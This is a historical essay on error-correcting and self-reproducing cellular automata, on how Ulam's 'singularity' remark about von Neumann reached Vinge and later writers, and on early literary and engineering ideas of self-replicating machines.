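At step 0, cell 5 is 1 and looks at cells 6 and 8, which are both 0, so it becomes 0. Cell 6 is 0 and looks at cells 5 and 3, which are both 1, so it becomes 1. The solid block breaks up from the right into alternating 1s and 0s, and scattered 1s cannot keep one another at 1 for long. Under the three-cell majority rule, the original block would have stayed forever.

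The rule stays the same if one exchanges 0 with 1 and left with right, so it also removes blocks of 0s from a row of 1s. Taati (2015), in *Restricted density classification in one dimension*, states the general result that any set of errors that fits within n cells disappears within 2n steps, which would be eight steps for the row above. Levin proved a bound which implies that a closed ring of more than about 178 cells corrects ten wrong cells within about 178 steps, even if they lie far apart.

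Both results assume that no new errors occur during the repair. Simulations by Gács and colleagues suggested that the row might keep its memory under low noise, but Kihong Park's 1996 thesis showed that it loses its memory if the errors strongly favour one state. Gács had already noticed the weakness in such rules, which carry information from one end of a block to the other without protecting it on the way. When Taati wrote, it was still not known whether the rule withstands evenly balanced noise.

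### Gács's proof

For years specialists conjectured that any single row of cells with unrestricted noise must eventually lose all information about its starting state. In 1978 Georgii Kurdyumov outlined a way to prevent this, but according to Gács, the presentation was too tentative for most researchers to take seriously. Gács worked out the missing construction himself and disproved the conjecture.

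Gács divides the row into blocks of equal length. Over a fixed number of steps, each block behaves like one cell of a second automaton, with some error correction built in. The simulated cells form blocks in the same way and simulate a third automaton, and so on without end. A rare error damages a block only if another error occurs close by, so if errors have probability ε on one level, they have probability roughly ε² on the next. If one ignores constant factors, an error rate of one in a thousand becomes one in a million on the second level and one in a trillion on the third.

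The blocks themselves are hard to keep intact because they exist only as states of cells, so errors can erase their boundaries. A later construction, in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács, 2018), handles serious damage by letting the remains of a block destroy themselves and having the neighbouring blocks rebuild it. Reproduction thus returns in a limited form as a means of repair, though the new block fills a gap and does not add to a population. The paper also shows that the hierarchy can form by itself from a row of cells that all start in the same state.

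This requires a very complex design. The cells need a very large number of states, and the proof published in 1986 fills 64 pages. *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array* (1988), by Gács and John Reif, describes a much simpler design in three dimensions. It keeps many copies of each symbol in a flat layer and corrects them with Toom's rule. But Gács later observed that nobody could build it to arbitrary size in physical space, because every correction produces heat and each cell would need its own route to remove that heat.

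*A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (2025) uses Gács's one-dimensional automaton to construct another that switches more than once between retaining and losing information about its initial state as the noise increases. It is not known how many times Gács's own automaton switches.

### Later machines in Europe and Japan

In the Netherlands in the 1970s, Paul Vitányi modelled sexual reproduction within von Neumann's framework. According to Sipper's summary, an automaton that reproduces alone needs one tape, while one that reproduces sexually needs two nearly identical tapes, divided into sections so that the offspring can combine features of both parents. Vitányi found that the resulting mixture closely matched recombination in nature.

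Hungarian researchers put the grid to practical use. In Szeged, Tamás Legendi's group designed parallel computers as arrays of cells.

By the 1990s many researchers had dropped the universal constructor. In 1984 the American Christopher Langton had built a loop of 86 cells that only copies itself, arguing that natural systems probably cannot construct everything either. In Japan, Kenichi Morita and Katsunobu Imai designed small self-reproducing loops for reversible cellular automata, in which every pattern has exactly one predecessor, so one can run the whole history backwards. The kind of error correction that Gács needs is impossible in such automata, because correcting an error means that two different patterns lead to the same one.

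In 1995, Ibáñez and colleagues returned to copying by inspection, which von Neumann had thought clumsy. Their loops have no fixed tape and produce the description while carrying it out. At Lausanne, Beuchat and Haenni built one of von Neumann's 29-state cells as an electronic module in a plastic box, with a display showing its state. They joined 25 modules into a pulser, a small component that sends out a fixed sequence of signals. In Odessa, Kononovich's *Model of Universal Informative Machine* (2011) proposed an abstract machine for turning information into material objects and named von Neumann's automaton and the living cell as its analogues.

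### Hardly a word about danger

The dangers discussed in this literature are dangers to the machine itself. Gács introduces his construction by worrying that errors will build up in long computations, and Levin introduces his by noting that computer parts become unreliable as they shrink towards molecular size. Neither considers what a machine that repairs itself might do to anyone else. Gács looks beyond mathematics once in his introduction, when he says that some of the principles of his proof seem to be those "of a biological or social organization".

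Wünsch came nearest to the subject when he asked, in his conclusion, what reproduction might mean for the future abilities of technical automata. He expected the open problems to have practical importance. He had just described Myhill's programs, which can improve without limit, and called the result surprising but not alarming. He cited a mathematical paper that Moore presented in 1961, but not Moore's popular article of 1956, which warned about artificial plants. Sipper included the 1956 article in a chart of the field's history. In his introduction, he named biology, nanotechnology and space exploration as reasons for studying self-replication, and mentioned no risks.

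These authors had less reason than Moore to think about danger. Moore's plants would have competed with people for space, but a pattern on an infinite grid has unlimited blank cells to spread into, and whoever runs the program can stop it. Control becomes an issue only when the machines need something that others need too, and most of the mathematics left out materials and energy.

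## The singularity remark: what Ulam reported and how it travelled

Von Neumann's name now often comes up in discussions of runaway technology, largely because of one sentence that Ulam wrote after von Neumann's death. The mathematicians who took up von Neumann's automata hardly mentioned danger.

### A sentence in an obituary

Ulam (1958) described his friend's life and work in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. On the fifth page, among memories of how von Neumann talked, he mentioned a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These made it seem that humanity was "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam then turned to von Neumann's sense of humour.

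Ulam's sentence about the singularity is a paraphrase without quotation marks, although just before it he quoted von Neumann directly on a different worry, that people might lose their curiosity about science. Ulam did not say when the conversation took place, who else took part, or who chose the word "singularity". The two men had been friends for 25 years, so the conversation could have taken place as early as the 1930s, though the subject suits the years after the atomic bomb better.

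Ulam settled the wording within eleven months of von Neumann's death. The letters and typescript of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that he sent a draft on 30 December 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had worked. He said he had written it in haste and asked what to add or leave out. The draft already contains the sentence about the singularity exactly as it was published. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he would not change anything. Ulam made small changes elsewhere before publication but left this sentence as it was.

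One of those changes bears on whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or Ulam's. Ulam wrote that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of history shaped his expectations of the future by a sort of "analytic prolongation", a phrase Ulam corrected in print to "analytic continuation". Like "essential singularity", this is a term from the mathematics of complex functions. Ulam was evidently inclined to describe history in such terms and could have supplied "singularity" himself. But he also recalled that von Neumann liked to comment on historical and social events in a mathematician's language, so the word could be either man's.

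By Ulam's account, von Neumann had a mixed record as a forecaster. Ulam said that most of his friend's guesses about the coming of the Second World War and its course were amazingly correct. After the war, however, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too purely rational a view of history, perhaps under the influence of game theory.

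### What the word means in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. It equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 100 at x = 0.01, grows beyond any limit as x approaches zero, and has no value at zero. Mathematicians call this kind of singularity a pole.

An essential singularity is less orderly. The standard example is e<sup>1/z</sup> at z = 0, where z can be a complex number, a point on a plane. At z = 0.1 the function equals e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, but at z = −0.1 it equals e<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.000045. If z approaches zero along the imaginary axis, at right angles to the real line, the size of the function stays at exactly 1 while its direction spins faster and faster. The function therefore neither approaches a single value nor simply grows to infinity as z approaches zero.

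Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where its values are known to a wider one. A mathematician can use it to get as close as they like to an essential singularity, but not to find a value there. If Ulam and von Neumann meant the term strictly, they had in mind a history that can be extrapolated only up to a certain point. That fits Ulam's phrase about human affairs "as we know them". This reading does not imply that humanity dies out or that anything becomes infinite.

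Ulam may, of course, have meant "essential" only in its everyday sense. A passing phrase in an obituary cannot bear much mathematical interpretation.

The remark doesn't mention self-reproducing machines or thinking machines. Ulam discussed the theory of automata thirty pages later, in a single paragraph that refers readers to Shannon's survey, and did not return to the singularity there. Near the end of the tribute, he wrote that von Neumann strongly believed the release of nuclear energy would change human life more deeply than any earlier technological discovery. If the conversation was about one particular technology, nuclear energy is the most likely candidate.

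### Von Neumann's own account

Von Neumann had published his own views on accelerating technology two and a half years before Ulam finished the draft. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for the business magazine *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) argued that the world was entering a crisis because it had become too small for its technology. He was then a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission. The essay does not contain the word "singularity".

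His argument starts from the industrial revolution, which brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, each making the others more effective. People mostly used the extra speed to do bigger things in the same time, over larger areas, rather than the same things in less time, because human reactions and habits limited how quickly things could be done. For almost two centuries, new territory and larger political units absorbed the tensions this caused. By the 1950s, the area affected was approaching the size of the earth, and there was no room left to expand.

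War was the clearest case. By 1940, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and nuclear weapons would soon put every country in that position. Von Neumann compared existing nations with a state the size of Manhattan fighting with the weapons of 1900. He expected the crisis to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and thought nobody could say when or how it would end. The heading above *Can We Survive Technology?* in *The Neumann Compendium*, a later selection of his papers, is blunter: "the globe is dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable".

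The blog Fabius Maximus reprints most of the rest of the essay in *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), with notes by its editor, Larry Kummer. Von Neumann thought energy might be free within a few decades. He also expected people to intervene in the climate, for example by spreading thin layers of coloured matter on ice so that it reflected less sunlight and melted. He added that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Kummer notes that energy is still not free, and that nobody can yet predict the climate in the detail von Neumann thought was close.

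Von Neumann's claims about automation are modest by comparison, and the essay describes no machine that reproduces, thinks or designs its successor. Machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes were already carrying out millions of planned operations a second, and he expected such machines to control factories and help with logistics and economic planning. He called the total progress in this field "explosive". He had used that word in 1949 for machines that build better machines, but in 1955 he was referring to improvements in how information moves within an organisation or a mechanism.

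He spent longer on whether people could stop dangerous technologies, and gave several reasons why they could not. The sciences are so intertwined that in the long run only a ban on all technological progress would work. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation would break down within a decade, as military secrecy does. A country that broke a ban would gain an advantage over those that kept it, so the ban would have to be worldwide. But an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the technology dangerous. He also thought such restraint was contrary to the spirit of the industrial age, and that only disaster could bring people to accept it.

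The third reason is the strongest, though it proves less than he wanted. A partial ban gives rivals a motive to cheat, but they may not always act on it, since countries can also gain from an agreement that others keep. Von Neumann preferred to abolish war, but doubted that the revulsion against it would last, because the revulsion after 1918 had not survived the next serious crisis. He concluded that "for progress there is no cure". He thought safety could only be relative, and that people would have to find it through a long series of small, correct decisions.

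Both the essay and the remark describe acceleration and the limits of foresight. Von Neumann thought that most first guesses about the effects of a new technology are wrong. But only the essay gives a reason to expect a break, which is the finite size of the earth. It is also more hopeful, as von Neumann wrote that mankind had passed similar tests before and "seems to have a congenital ability to come through".

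The essay may be a full statement of what von Neumann told Ulam, but Ulam's tribute is not independent of it. Ulam had evidently read the essay by the time he wrote the tribute, because he quoted its opening phrase, "the great globe itself", in a passage on controlling the weather. Reading the essay could have influenced how he remembered an older conversation.

Readers have drawn opposite lessons from the essay. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints only the closing paragraphs, which call for patience, flexibility and intelligence. In France, Annie Gouilleux translated the whole essay as *Pourrons-nous survivre à la technologie ?*, and its preface calls von Neumann an abominable scientist and one of humanity's worst enemies. Readers of the Hungarian translation could learn von Neumann's own view of accelerating technology without encountering the word "singularity"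 or Ulam's name.

### From faster progress to cleverer machines

In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines would cause the break. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, and therefore one better than itself. Its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He considered it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

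The argument gives a good reason to expect a second machine better than the first. It gives less reason to expect an explosion, because it does not establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never reaches 20. For an explosion, the gains must not shrink too quickly, or the time between them must shrink fast enough to compensate.

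Good's machines improve because they understand what they are doing, whereas von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton passes on whatever its description tape contains, including random changes, without any understanding. Both men wrote of an explosion, but von Neumann's remark about explosive construction did not appear in print until 1966, so Good cannot have taken the idea from a published text.

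Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer in San Diego, linked the word "singularity" to the idea of superhuman intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, predicted that people would create intelligence greater than their own within thirty years. This intelligence might arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people closely linked to computers, or in people whose brains biologists had improved. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

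Vinge called this event a singularity because existing models would fail at that point. Greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence in still less time. He compared the change to the rise of human beings, who can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them in the world.

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in full as evidence that a few people had seen the change coming in the 1950s. He commented that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but apparently had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

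The second half of this comment is right, as far as anyone can tell from Ulam's tribute and the *Fortune* essay, but the first half goes beyond the evidence. Vinge had correctly introduced the passage as Ulam's paraphrase, but a few lines later he credited the word to von Neumann without reservation. Anyone who knew the remark only from Vinge would naturally think von Neumann had coined the term.

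Vinge also thought that Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. A machine such as Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge did not believe that governments could prevent it either. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else achieves it first. Von Neumann had made a similar argument about bans in general in 1955.

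By 1993, "singularity" could mean a point where a function breaks down, the limit to familiar human affairs that Ulam reported, or the arrival of intelligence beyond the human. Good's intelligence explosion, which he described without using the word, is a possible mechanism for the third.

### Did Vinge get the word from Ulam?

Vinge had been using "singularity" for ten years before he quoted Ulam. According to Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, he wrote in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 that once people created intelligences greater than their own, society would go through a transition resembling the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole. This image comes from physics and does not depend on Ulam's account.

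Vinge later explained the name with two analogies in the slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005). In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing necessarily becomes infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Under a separate heading, Vinge compared his singularity with other radical changes, such as fire, agriculture and printing, and cited Ulam's tribute as an example of the idea that technical progress may become incomprehensibly fast and complex.

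Vinge thus treated von Neumann as a forerunner with a related idea. He may have read Ulam's tribute before 1983 and half remembered it, since mathematicians read the *Bulletin*. The black hole comparison and the slides don't rule this out. But the safest conclusion is that both men borrowed an ordinary mathematical term, and that Vinge later found, or recalled, von Neumann's use of it.

In the slides, Vinge gave the title of Ulam's article as "Tribute to John von Neumann", but the *Bulletin* printed it as "John von Neumann 1903-1957". A later author who cites the "Tribute" quite possibly took the reference from Vinge, or from someone who had read him, rather than from the *Bulletin*.

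### The gap before 1993

No quotation of the remark between 1958 and 1993 has been found in any language. Two searches in Russian found no Soviet citation from those years, but this is weak evidence because the searches could easily have missed a sentence quoted in passing in a popular Soviet magazine. Polish and Hungarian publications have not been searched.

Some Soviet readers could certainly have seen the sentence. Specialists interested in automata had a reason to look up the same issue of the *Bulletin*, because it contained Shannon's survey. The issue was still well known to Russian scientists decades later. Monastyrskiĭ (2004), in *John von Neumann*, a biography in a Russian physics journal, singles it out as particularly interesting because famous mathematicians who had known von Neumann well wrote the articles. Monastyrskiĭ also describes von Neumann as virtually unknown to the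 general public, so his name alone would not have given most Russians a reason to repeat the remark.

Ulam's memoir, *Adventures of a Mathematician*, came out in 1976 and could have brought the story to people who didn't read mathematical journals. Whether Ulam retold the conversation there is an open question. It matters for Poland, where he was born and had studied, because a Polish reader who met the remark in the memoir would have had it from Ulam himself, without Vinge's comments.

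Even a complete silence about Ulam's sentence would be easy to understand. It was a passing recollection among forty pages of mathematics and biography, and it came with no theory. It became worth quoting once Vinge had a theory for which it could be cited as a precedent.

### Vinge's essay in other languages

The notice at the head of Vinge's essay allowed anyone to copy, translate and distribute the whole text in any medium, as long as the notice stayed in place. Jan Kučera's Czech translation, Vinge's *Singularita* (1998), appeared five years after the original, so the remark was available in Czech by then, forty years after Ulam published it. The translation's notice permits only non-commercial distribution.

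In 2019 the Moscow publisher AST issued Vinge's *Сингулярность*, a Russian book edition translated by M. Levin and V. Grishechkin, in a series of classics. A print run for the general public is a sign of how familiar the subject had become. But 2019 is late, and other Russian versions may well have circulated earlier, since Vinge freely allowed translation.

The Russian wording changes the remark in three ways. Ulam wrote of "one conversation" without naming the participants, whereas the Russian has "our conversation", which makes Ulam one of them. He probably was, but he did not say so. He also wrote that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, while in the Russian the changes *testify* to its approach, which presents an impression as evidence. Finally, the translators rendered "essential singularity" as *sushchestvennaya singulyarnost'*, which sounds more like "a substantial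 singularity". Russian mathematicians use *sushchestvenno osobaya tochka*, literally an "essentially special point", so they might miss the mathematical allusion that an American mathematician would notice at once.

The Russian edition keeps Vinge's comment that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress, so careful readers could see that the remark was not a prediction of superhuman machines. But where Vinge wrote of an "intellectual runaway", the translators used a phrase meaning "explosion of intellect", close to their phrase for Good's idea. In Russian, Vinge therefore seems to agree with Good in wording as well as substance.

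The idea also reached Hungarians as news. The website TTE published *2020 utan lesz okosabb a gep nalunk* ("After 2020 the Machine Will Be Smarter than Us"), based on an interview with Vinge when he was 62, so it dates from about 2007. It summarises his 1993 essay as the view that exponential growth in technology will lead to a point beyond which nobody can foresee the consequences. Apart from its headline, the item is closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's definition, because the cause it gives is technology in general. No Polish or Hungarian edition of the whole essay can be dated securely.

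Hungarians now also commemorate von Neumann for the singularity. In his preface to the 2023 Hungarian selection of von Neumann's writings, Ropolyi cites *Nature Reviews Physics*, whose editors had noticed that the English Wikipedia connects von Neumann with more than 120 subjects. Ropolyi's examples include artificial life, quantum logic and the technological singularity. The remark thus reached Budapest through Wikipedia and an English-language physics journal.

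Ropolyi also lists two popular biographies of von Neumann available in Hungary, a novelistic one by István Wisinger from 2018 and a 2023 translation of Ananyo Bhattacharya's. By then, Hungarians could come across the remark in many ways besides the *Bulletin* or Vinge.

The best-known promoter of the idea outside specialist circles is Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave it a mass audience. He also wrote the foreword to the 2012 edition of von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain*. This pairing can mislead readers, because von Neumann's text contains no prediction that machines will overtake people.

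### A Russian singularity from population figures

A different singularity, which owes nothing obvious to Ulam, became prominent in Russian work. In 1960 the Austrian-born scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Apart from a slight adjustment to the exponent, it has the form

N = C / (2026.87 − t)

where N is the number of people, t is the year and C is a constant. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the population becomes infinite. That moment is 13 November 2026.

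One can test the formula without knowing C. In 1960, the world had about 3 billion people and 66.87 years remained. By the formula, the population should have doubled to 6 billion when half that time was left, in mid-1993, and doubled again to 12 billion when a quarter was left, in early 2010. The true number was a little lower in 1993, about 5.5 billion, and far lower in 2010, about 7 billion.

This curve is a hyperbola. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, whereas an exponential curve always takes the same time to double and never becomes infinite. In the terms used above, the hyperbola has a pole. If Ulam was using "essential singularity" strictly, he was describing a different kind of singularity.

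The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitsa later developed his own theory of population growth from the same curve. Another Russian physicist, Alexander Panov, applied it to the whole history of life. He listed major turning points from the origin of life to the information revolution and plotted how often they occurred. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared this list with a similar one by Theodore Modis in Geneva, which Kurzweil had used in his 2005 book. The article also appeared in Russian in the same issue of the journal, as *Сингулярность XXI века в контексте Большой истории*.

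For Modis's list, Korotayev found the formula

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the number of turning points per year. In 1829, 200 years were left, so y = 2.054 / 200, or about 0.0103. That is one turning point every 97 years, roughly the pace at which one thinks of the industrial revolution and its successors. Other years follow in the same way:

| Year | Years left before 2029 | Average time between turning points |
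|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2,000 | 974 years |
| 1829 | 200 | 97 years |
| 2009 | 20 | 9.7 years |
| 2027 | 2 | just under a year |
| 2029 | 0 | the formula gives no value |

Each time the remaining years fall to a tenth, the pace increases tenfold. Korotayev expresses the same pattern in terms of acceleration. When the pace doubles, the rate at which it is increasing quadruples. He criticises Kurzweil for calling this growth exponential. Kurzweil had correctly explained a mathematical singularity with a diagram of a hyperbola, but did not notice that his chart of history a few pages earlier had the same shape.

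Korotayev reports that the formula accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in Modis's series. Panov's list gives a date of 2027 instead of 2029, and both Panov and Modis told Korotayev they had not known of each other's work. This evidence, together with von Foerster's population formula, persuaded him that evolution on earth follows a simple law of acceleration.

The curve should be treated with more caution. The intervals in the list range from billions of years to decades, and over such a range a smooth curve can fit very well even if many intervals are out by a factor of two. The compilers also choose which events to include. People remember recent changes in more detail than ancient ones, and a list with a few landmarks from the Stone Age and several from the last century will produce a curve that steepens towards the present. Two compilers can produce such lists independently because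 they share this bias. Population figures do not depend on a choice of events, but the population had already fallen well below the curve before the predicted date.

Korotayev introduces the singularity through Kurzweil's popularity and names neither Ulam nor Vinge when he sets out the problem. He derives his formula by comparing Panov's and Modis's lists, and relates it to von Foerster's. Von Foerster published two years after Ulam, so he could have read the tribute, as could Kapitsa and Panov later. It would not have helped them much, since Ulam gave no formula, data or date. A hyperbola fitted to accelerating growth has a singularity, which is the ordinary mathematical term, so they could have arrived at the word without Ulam.

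Russian writing on the singularity may still be linked to von Neumann indirectly. Russian authors who took the subject from Kurzweil were joining a discussion that Vinge had helped to start, and Vinge had traced it back to von Neumann. That would explain how the word "singularity" came to be applied to a question about history, but not where the equations came from.

Korotayev argues that there is no reason to predict an acceleration of many orders of magnitude around 2029, although the formula seems to imply one. He thinks the date more probably marks an inflection point, after which global development will gradually slow down.

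## Self-replicating machines conceived without von Neumann

A Hungarian novelist and a Czech playwright imagined machines that make more of their own kind while von Neumann was still at school. The German engineer Konrad Zuse was making notes on such machines in 1941, seven years before von Neumann's Hixon lecture, and Ulam remembered discussing them in Poland around 1930. None of these people could have taken the idea from von Neumann then. Some of them may have shared an older source, and one or two could conceivably have influenced him.

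### Thimbles and bumblebees

In Butler's *Erewhon*, a traveller reaches a country whose people abolished machinery after a civil war over it. Three chapters present the book that led to the war, including its arguments that machines can reproduce. Trogemann (2008) discusses these arguments alongside von Neumann's design in *Architekturen maschineller Selbstreproduktion* ("Architectures of Machine Self-Reproduction").

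One objection was that machines cannot reproduce because people have to build them. Butler replied that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. The bumblebee is part of that system, and people may be part of the machines' system in the same way. Another objection was that machines do not make their own kind. Thimbles, for example, are made by machinery, not by other thimbles. Butler answered that a butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, and only then a butterfly. Machines of one kind could likewise make machines of another kind, and so on until the first kind appeared again.

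Trogemann treats the thimble example as an early version of the belief, refuted by von Neumann's design, that machines can make only simpler machines, but the two concerns differ slightly. Butler's objector noticed that the machine makes a different kind of thing from itself, while von Neumann asked how a machine could make something at least as complicated as itself. Butler answered that machines can reproduce as a group, even if no single machine can make all the others, but he did not ask where the group's plans would be stored.

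The idea is older than Butler. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) describes the German-born inventor John Adolphus Etzler, who in 1833 proposed a society in which machines would do all the work. The machines would cast goods from moulds and also make more machines and moulds, so only the first set would cost anything. Etzler assumed that their number would grow tenfold each year, which would turn one machine into a billion in nine years, far faster than Moore's artificial plants would multiply.

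Taylor compares Etzler's mould with the description tape, since each stores the form of something the machine will make. He adds that a machine could hardly contain a mould of itself, though a group of machines might hold moulds for one another's parts. A mould also allows far fewer heritable changes than a coded tape does.

Etzler published 26 years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, so the sight of factories was evidently enough to suggest self-reproducing machines. Darwin supplied the idea that they might also evolve. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of Taylor and Dorin's 2020 history of the subject, describes several extended discussions of evolving machines within a decade of Darwin's book. Butler therefore helped spread an idea that others could also form from factories and Darwin's theory.

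### Budapest, 1916

Frigyes Karinthy, a well-known Budapest humorist, published a Hungarian translation of *Gulliver's Travels* in 1914. Two years later he sent Gulliver on another journey in his novel *Utazás Faremidóba* ("Voyage to Faremido"). At the start of the First World War, a huge mechanical bird plucks Gulliver from a seaplane and takes him to a planet inhabited by machines called solasis, which communicate in music.

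Gulliver visits a vast factory where the solasis, in the English translation that Taylor quotes, "manufactured their equals from metals and minerals". They start each new solasi with the energy source inside its body, such as steam or an electric accumulator. Six or seven of them work on each one, and all are of the same sex, so Gulliver calls the new machine their companion and not their child. He finds the method more complicated than the human one but more reliable, because the makers can examine every part and assemble it without a fault. Karinthy does not explain where the first solasis came from.

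Von Neumann was twelve when the novel appeared, so its machines could not have been derived from his work. The novel has nothing like his description tape. The solasis do not copy by inspection either, since they check the parts they are about to use but do not examine an existing body to learn how to build the next. They are intelligent, and presumably know how to make a solasi as a watchmaker knows how to make a watch, though with six or seven at work, each might know only its own share.

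Von Neumann could have read Karinthy's novel and been influenced by it, since he grew up in Budapest, where Karinthy was famous, and Hungarian was his first language. But Taylor, who added the novel to the history of the subject, reports no connection between the two men, and no remark by von Neumann about the book has come to light. The novel depicts machines making their equals, but it contains neither the problem von Neumann later set himself nor its solution.

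The case for Butler as Karinthy's source is also incomplete. Taylor points out that *Erewhon* already had machines reproducing as a group, but he does not claim that Karinthy had read it. Both books are also satirical voyages to unknown countries, but Karinthy had translated Swift and could have taken that form from him. The factory may have come from Butler, from general discussion of Darwinism or from an actual factory.

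### Prague, 1920

Four years after Karinthy's novel, the Czech writer Karel Čapek published the play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), which introduced the word "robot". His robots work in the factories that produce them and can make more of themselves without human supervision. Taylor puts this in the same class as Karinthy's factory because in both, machines jointly make others of their own kind. Unlike the metal solasis, Čapek's robots are made of artificial living matter.

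Čapek came closer than Karinthy to giving the machines a separate description. The recipe for the living matter is in a manuscript, and one of the human characters burns it. The robots then revolt, kill nearly everyone, and find that they cannot make more robots. Reproduction in the play depends on a written plan, and its loss makes the whole population sterile, much as damage to the tape makes von Neumann's offspring sterile. But the robots do not carry the recipe inside them or pass a copy to each new robot.

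The play *R.U.R.* was famous well before 1948, so von Neumann may easily have known of it, as may almost anyone who later wrote about machines that multiply and turn on their makers, including Dneprov and Lem. It is therefore a strong candidate for a common source of stories about revolt, but it is little help in tracing where any particular design came from.

### A conversation in Lwów

In his 1976 memoir, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, Ulam recalled that he and the mathematician Stanisław Mazur discussed in 1929 or 1930 whether automata could exist that would "replicate themselves, given a supply of some inert material". He placed their talks at the polytechnic in Lwów (then in Poland, now Lviv, Ukraine).

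If Ulam remembered correctly, he had considered the question in Poland about eighteen years before von Neumann lectured on it. The theory that Polish readers received from abroad would then have had a Polish forerunner. It might even have had a Polish origin, if Ulam had mentioned the talks to von Neumann and prompted his work. No record shows that he did, and Ulam suggested the cellular framework to von Neumann only after the kinematic model.

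Ulam was recalling the conversation 46 years later, in 1976, when he had known about von Neumann's machine for decades. His phrase "a supply of some inert material" closely matches the parts floating around the kinematic model, so the later idea may have influenced his memory. However, he named his companion and the place, admitted that he was unsure of the year, and claimed only that they had asked a question. If he had been inventing a claim to priority, he would probably have claimed more. A letter from the time or a statement by Mazur would help to test his account. The Scottish Book, the Lwów mathematicians' notebook of unsolved problems, would not, because they began it only in 1935.

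It is reasonable to believe that the two men talked about self-reproducing automata, but also to be cautious about the wording. They probably had nothing like von Neumann's answer, which he built on Turing's universal machine of 1936. Nobody published the conversation, so it could influence only the people who heard of it. Lem grew up in the same city, but he was about eight at the time.

### Zuse's technical germ-cell

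Konrad Zuse (1910–1995) built some of the first program-controlled computers, in Berlin in the 1930s and 1940s. The city's Technical University gave him an honorary doctorate on 28 May 1957. His acceptance lecture, *Gedanken zur Automation und zum Problem der technischen Keimzelle* ("Thoughts on Automation and on the Problem of the Technical Germ-Cell") (Zuse, 1957), was about machines that rebuild themselves. The text appeared in a volume of an operations research journal dated 1956/57, and some catalogues list it under 1956. That date would place it in the same year as Moore's article on artificial plants, which came out the year before Zuse spoke.

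Automation in the 1950s served mainly mass production, and he wanted it to cover goods that differ from one order to the next. For this he imagined a workshop with enough different machines to make every machine in it. A complete list of what the workshop needs is hard to draw up, because each item requires others. A lathe needs a motor, the motor needs wire, and the wire needs a machine to draw it, which needs a motor of its own. The workshop can reproduce only when everything on the list can be made with other things on the list. Such a workshop could also make machines that are not on the list, and so build up other industries.

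Zuse then asked what the simplest initial workshop would be from which a complete industrial plant could "crystallise". He called this workshop the technical germ-cell and compared it with the axioms from which a mathematical theory follows. Like von Neumann's complexity threshold, the germ-cell is a minimum, but Zuse wanted to know how little an engineer would have to build before the rest could build itself.

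Zuse's next step has no counterpart in von Neumann's work. He proposed that a germ-cell could make a slightly smaller copy of itself, that the copy could make a smaller one still, and so on down to microscopic size. He called the last copy the "real germ-cell". If each workshop were a tenth smaller than its parent, a workshop ten metres long would have descendants a hundredth of a millimetre long after about 131 generations. Running the sequence backwards would produce a full-sized factory. Future engineers might then plant factories instead of building them, and supply only raw materials and energy while the factories grew.

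Zuse's machines become smaller in each generation without becoming simpler, so they do not degenerate in the way von Neumann worried about. But the same design would not work at every scale. When a part shrinks to a hundredth of its length, its surface shrinks to a ten-thousandth and its weight to a millionth, so sticking and friction matter far more relative to weight. Zuse conceded that different sizes would need different physical principles and manufacturing methods, and left the problem to future research. The problem is large because a workshop that must redesign itself at many stages needs much more than a list of its own machines.

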